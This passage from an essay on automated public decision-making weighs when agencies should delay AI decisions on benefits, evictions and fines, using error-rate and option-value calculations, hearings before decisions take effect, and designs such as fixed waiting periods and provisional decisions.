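As e approaches zero, so does the left side, while the right side approaches €6. So if waiting costs anything, this kind of delay is wasteful once the AI is accurate enough. But under the accuracy assumption the AI can still make mistakes, and the error rate that justifies delay is much lower in serious cases. If a wrong decision cost €10,000 and nothing else changed, delay would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.12%. For Pavel's €60 parking fine, with L and B both set at €60, the AI would have to be wrong more than 18% of the time for delay to be worthwhile.

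Delay is harder to justify when reviewers are less reliable. If officials did no better than the experts who reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and overturned every decision they disagreed with, the error rate needed to justify delay in the original example would rise from 1.2% to 3.3%.

An agency rarely knows its AI's error rate exactly. If it thinks rates of 0.5% and 3% are equally likely, it should use the average, 1.75%, which is high enough to justify delay here. It can revise its estimate as reviewers find errors, so the first year of review is worth more than the value the formula gives.

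The calculation is also based on separate errors, but a software fault can affect many people at once. Suppose a faulty update makes five of the city's 80 benefit decisions wrong each working day. If auditors take eight working days to notice, 40 people will have received wrong decisions. A two-week hold would let the agency correct all 40 before any took effect, without an official reading every file. This is probably the best reason to delay decisions after an update, even if the system was very accurate before.

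### Keeping options open

Economists have a more precise argument for delaying irreversible actions. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for environmental decisions, such as whether to build on wild land. They called the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action.

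Suppose a city is considering whether to demolish an old housing estate to make room for a railway station. The national government will decide in a year whether to build the line, and there is a 50% chance it will. Demolition would gain the city €10 million if the line is built and lose it €6 million if not, in which case the tenants would also have been moved for nothing. The expected value of demolishing now is €2 million. Waiting lets the city avoid the possible loss by demolishing only if the line is approved, which raises the expected value to €5 million before counting the cost of the delay. The city should therefore wait if a year's delay costs less than €3 million.

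Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the general rule with a two-period model. If B is the uncertain benefit of going ahead, and doing nothing is worth zero, the option value is

E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0),

where E means the expected value. The first term describes someone who learns what B is and then chooses, while the second describes someone who must choose first. In the example they are €5 million and €2 million. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns more can still make the choice she would have made without the information. It does not depend on a dislike of risk either. But, as Fisher points out, postponing the decision gains nothing unless the decision-maker learns something by waiting.

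An accurate AI removes this reason for delay only if it can predict what the government will do. Even if an AI's 50% estimate for the railway is perfectly calibrated, the city would still do better to wait. An AI that compares only demolishing now with never demolishing would correctly recommend demolition of the two, but the comparison omits the better option of waiting.

However, a better AI would include waiting among its options and recommend it. Option value is therefore a reason to delay a decision, but not a reason for a person to make it. It supports human deliberation only if people are more likely than the AI to notice that an act is irreversible or that useful information is coming.

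Authorities can also learn by acting rather than waiting. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), the economist Michael Hanemann notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not the development went ahead. Parole is different because keeping Daniel in prison for another year would show the board how he behaves there, but not how he would behave outside. A few supervised weekends at home would teach it more. When learning requires action, a small, reversible step may be better than doing nothing.

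Waiting can also provide facts that do not exist yet, which neither the most accurate AI nor the officials it would replace can use today. An AI could judge Tomas as well as any official today and still do worse than an official who waited until his next rent payment was due, although software could wait for that date too. The agency should have a definite reason to expect useful information from a delay. There is always more to learn about a person, so a rule of waiting for the full context would never allow a decision.

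### Objecting before it is too late

Pavel can pay his parking fine, challenge it and get his money back if he wins. But if Tomas is evicted and wins his challenge three months later, someone else may be living in his flat. The contestation claim therefore requires more than a right to complain afterwards when winning later cannot repair most of the harm. In those cases, the affected person needs a hearing before the decision takes effect.

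Legal systems usually leave some time between making a rule and enforcing it against a person. COHUBICOL's *Computational legalism* describes law as a system built around delay, flexible interpretation and later remedy, and argues that code can be more powerful and less adaptable. For example, a software-controlled lock can shut someone out of their home without anyone having to come to the door.

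Susser discusses a related warning from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain about "perfect enforcement". Rules are often badly drafted, so software that enforces them without exception also enforces their mistakes. Imperfect enforcement limits a government that goes too far. Sometimes even the supposed victim would rather ignore a breach, as when a musician enjoys the free publicity from an unauthorised copy. The city might likewise prefer to overlook a tenant's late rent every August, but it couldn't do so if eviction were automatic.

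Accuracy weakens part of this argument, because hearings before an accurate system's decisions take effect would correct few mistakes. If one eviction in 100 is wrong, the city has to offer all 100 tenants a hearing to protect one of them, because it doesn't know which eviction is wrong. But Tomas may accept every fact in his file and ask for an exception, or argue that the rule itself is unreasonable. Applying the rule correctly doesn't resolve either issue. This part of the contestation claim therefore holds even if the system is accurate, although it requires a hearing beforehand only when waiting until afterwards would do lasting harm.

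The time allowed also has to be long enough for people to use. Susser argues that people need time to understand and question a decision, and that very fast and frequent decisions may seem beyond challenge. He says this could affect legitimacy, by which he mostly means perceived legitimacy, because he is concerned with whether people voluntarily accept decisions. If an eviction notice takes effect in two hours, Tomas is formally allowed to object but has almost no real chance of doing so in time.

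### Time for someone to adopt the decision

The last reason for delay depends least on the AI's accuracy. If a panel must answer for Tomas's eviction, its members need time to examine the AI's reasons and decide whether to accept them. They need this time even if they are certain to accept, because a perfect recommendation is still not their decision if it takes effect before they have read it.

But this reason assumes that someone must adopt each decision, so it can't be used to prove the official-deliberation claim. A person who accepts Susienka's argument about bearing the weight of grave decisions will think that Viktor's judge needs time before sentencing him, but someone who rejects it may see no purpose in the wait. Adding up Marta's income requires no further pause on either view, because the council adopted the rule by passing it.

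Reading files may also teach caseworkers how rules affect people, though this benefit is hard to see in any single case. *Slow AI and The Culture of Speed* (Kozlowska, 2021) gives the example of a teacher who uses software to mark essays. He has more time to spend with his students, but learns less about them from their writing. Caseworkers who stop reading files might similarly take longer to discover that a rule about redundancy payments is hurting people, which would be a loss even if every refusal was correct under the rule. An agency could get much of the same benefit by having caseworkers read a sample of files without delaying the rest.

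### The costs of waiting

People who recommend delay usually picture someone like Tomas, who benefits from it, but many others want a decision quickly. If Marta's city handles 20,000 benefit applications a year and holds each for two weeks, the hold will keep about 770 people waiting at any time. Some will borrow money or miss rent payments. A two-week wait before removing a child from a violent home could be far worse. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* defends the time that democracy takes, but it also calls a sluggish response to a pandemic or climate change close to criminal.

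Governments can also use delay to obstruct people. One example Susser takes from the political theorist Elizabeth Cohen is the mandatory waiting period before an abortion, which the state uses to limit access to a legally protected right. A government that disliked rent support could impose a similar wait on applicants and describe it as careful consideration.

A related objection is that delay favours the status quo. Landlords who oppose a new safety rule gain from every month of consultation, as Luis does from every month before the custody hearing. This is true of many procedures, but option value does not always favour doing nothing. If Marta is about to lose her home over unpaid rent, postponing her application closes an option that paying her for a month would keep open. The city should ask which choice it could most easily reverse, and sometimes that will be quick action.

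The most common problem may be that nobody uses the time. If d is zero in the formula above, delay can never be worthwhile. Kozlowska suggests that systems should pause so that a person can interpret the output, consult other experts, and confirm or override it. This is a sensible purpose for a pause, but if an official handles forty files a day, the city won't give him longer for each one by holding them for two weeks. After the first two weeks, forty files will still become due every day, so he needs fewer files or more colleagues.

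An agency might still like a delay because it looks thoughtful. Saward distinguishes how fast politicians act from how fast they appear to act. His example is a mayor who publicly promises a quick response but privately considers her options with care. An agency could do the reverse by accepting the AI's answer on Monday and announcing it two weeks later.

Automating decisions may save less time than it seems to. Susser argues that fast decisions can shift work to the appeals office, as happened when social media companies automated moderation and later had to build slow appeal procedures. Suppose software saves officials six minutes on each of 1,000 cases, or 100 hours. If 200 people appeal and each appeal takes 45 minutes, the agency spends 150 hours on appeals, a net loss of 50 hours if nobody appealed before. An accurate system would produce fewer justified appeals, but people who don't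 understand or trust a decision may appeal anyway.

Agencies that measure only speed may not notice this. Susser cites Virginia Eubanks's account of how Indiana automated welfare enrolment. The contract treated call-centre response times, but not the accuracy of decisions, as a key measure of performance, and the targets encouraged workers to close cases too early.

### Representatives at machine speed

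Some researchers would speed up democratic control rather than slow down AI systems. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to act much faster than human regulators can respond. They warn that countries that keep making decisions at human speed may lose many of the benefits of AI and struggle to compete. In one of their examples, a powerful company's AI obtains permits for an infrastructure project that displaces many people before they can respond democratically.

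They propose AI representatives that can negotiate limits on such a project in real time, based on the public's values. They accept that using people's earlier preferences to guess what they would approve would not be enough, because representatives that did so would lack accountability and people change their minds when circumstances change.

They would therefore give the representatives more detail about people's values. One method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted to quote the Bible to her, but on reflection they considered whether she could talk to trusted people with more experience. Participants then judged whether following one value instead of another would make a person wiser, and the researchers combined these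 judgments into a map of the group's values. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

This result is impressive for such a divisive question, but it measures perceived legitimacy, and the participants were advising a chatbot, not making a law. Edelman and colleagues describe the wider approach as mostly theoretical and leave open whether the method can work for larger and more varied populations. The AI representatives would also share a problem with the perfect simulation of public debate, since they might correctly predict what residents would accept without the residents having accepted it.

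A city controls how fast it issues permits, so the permit example doesn't show that it needs such representatives. However quickly the company's AI can fill in the forms, the council can give people 60 days to respond before it approves any project that would displace them. This could cost the city some investment if a neighbouring city approves projects in a day. The delay may be worth that loss, and cities could reduce the loss by agreeing on a common minimum period.

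The proposal is more convincing when the government does not control how long it has to decide, as in missile defence or a cyberattack on a hospital. In the hospital case, an AI with prior authorisation could isolate the network within seconds, and officials could review its action an hour later. The AI would be using limited emergency powers, which is a much smaller role than representing the public.

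AI representatives could also help prepare a decision faster. They might negotiate with the company overnight and give the council a draft agreement the next morning, with each side's objections attached. The council and the residents would then have 60 days to discuss it. They would get most of the benefit of fast negotiation without letting the AI commit them to anything.

### Designing the delay

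The simplest way to delay decisions is a fixed waiting period. Saward lists formal pauses among the ways to build what he calls slow democracy, for example to invite public comment, study a policy's practical effects or run a pilot project. He also suggests voting in several stages. Everyone knows when a fixed period ends, and an agency can't shorten it by calling a case routine. The disadvantage is that minor cases have to wait as long as serious ones. Delaying 20,000 decisions a year at €5 each would cost €100,000, even if only 1,000 of them could do serious harm.

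Delaying only those 1,000 decisions would cost €5,000, but someone has to identify them. If the AI did so and missed one in ten, 100 grave decisions would take effect without a pause. A legislature could instead list consequences that anyone can recognise, such as losing a home, custody of a child or one's liberty. It could add the first use of a new interpretation, since one mistake may affect thousands of later cases. A list will include some easy cases and omit some serious ones, but people can see and dispute what is on it.

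An agency should delay a decision because of the harm it could do to a person, not because of that person's importance to the agency. Susser describes a Facebook programme called XCheck, which the Wall Street Journal revealed in 2021. Facebook's ordinary system often removed posts that its rules allowed, so the company gave politicians, celebrities and other prominent users an additional, slower review by better-trained staff. A housing agency would be doing much the same thing if it reviewed refusals carefully only when a councillor or journalist was likely to hear about them.

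Provisional decisions avoid some of the harm of waiting. The AI's decision takes effect immediately, but it either expires after a limited time or remains provisional until a person confirms it. This works well if the authorities can fully undo the decision. A bank might freeze a suspicious payment for a day, for example, and release it if the customer explains.

Reversing an act does not always reverse its effects. Susser reports that American lenders have installed devices in borrowers' cars, mainly those of people with poor credit, that can disable a car as soon as the borrower misses a payment. The lender can switch the car back on tomorrow, but that does not help a borrower who needs to take a sick child to hospital tonight.

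A provisional eviction should also lapse after two weeks unless an official confirms it. If it became final by default, a busy official could evict Tomas by doing nothing.

For benefits, the city could pay people while they contest a refusal. Suppose it refuses 100 applicants, two of them wrongly, and rent support is €300 a month. If all 100 contested the refusal, paying them for two months would cost €60,000, or €30,000 for each wrongly refused applicant. If only ten did, including those two, it would cost €6,000. More people would probably object if they received two months' support for doing so, so the real cost would be between these figures. The city would also have to decide whether to reclaim the money from people who lost their challenge, which could mean pursuing poor families for debts that its own procedure had created.

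A city could combine different designs. Pavel's fine could take effect at once because a refund would repair most of the harm. A family with an urgent need could receive provisional support on the day it applied, and Tomas could keep his flat until a panel had heard him. Changes to the rules or the software could have the longest fixed delay because they affect everyone. Before an update, the agency could repeat its published test on invented families and give residents 60 days to comment. Once the council had approved the new version, most families could get an answer within minutes of applying.
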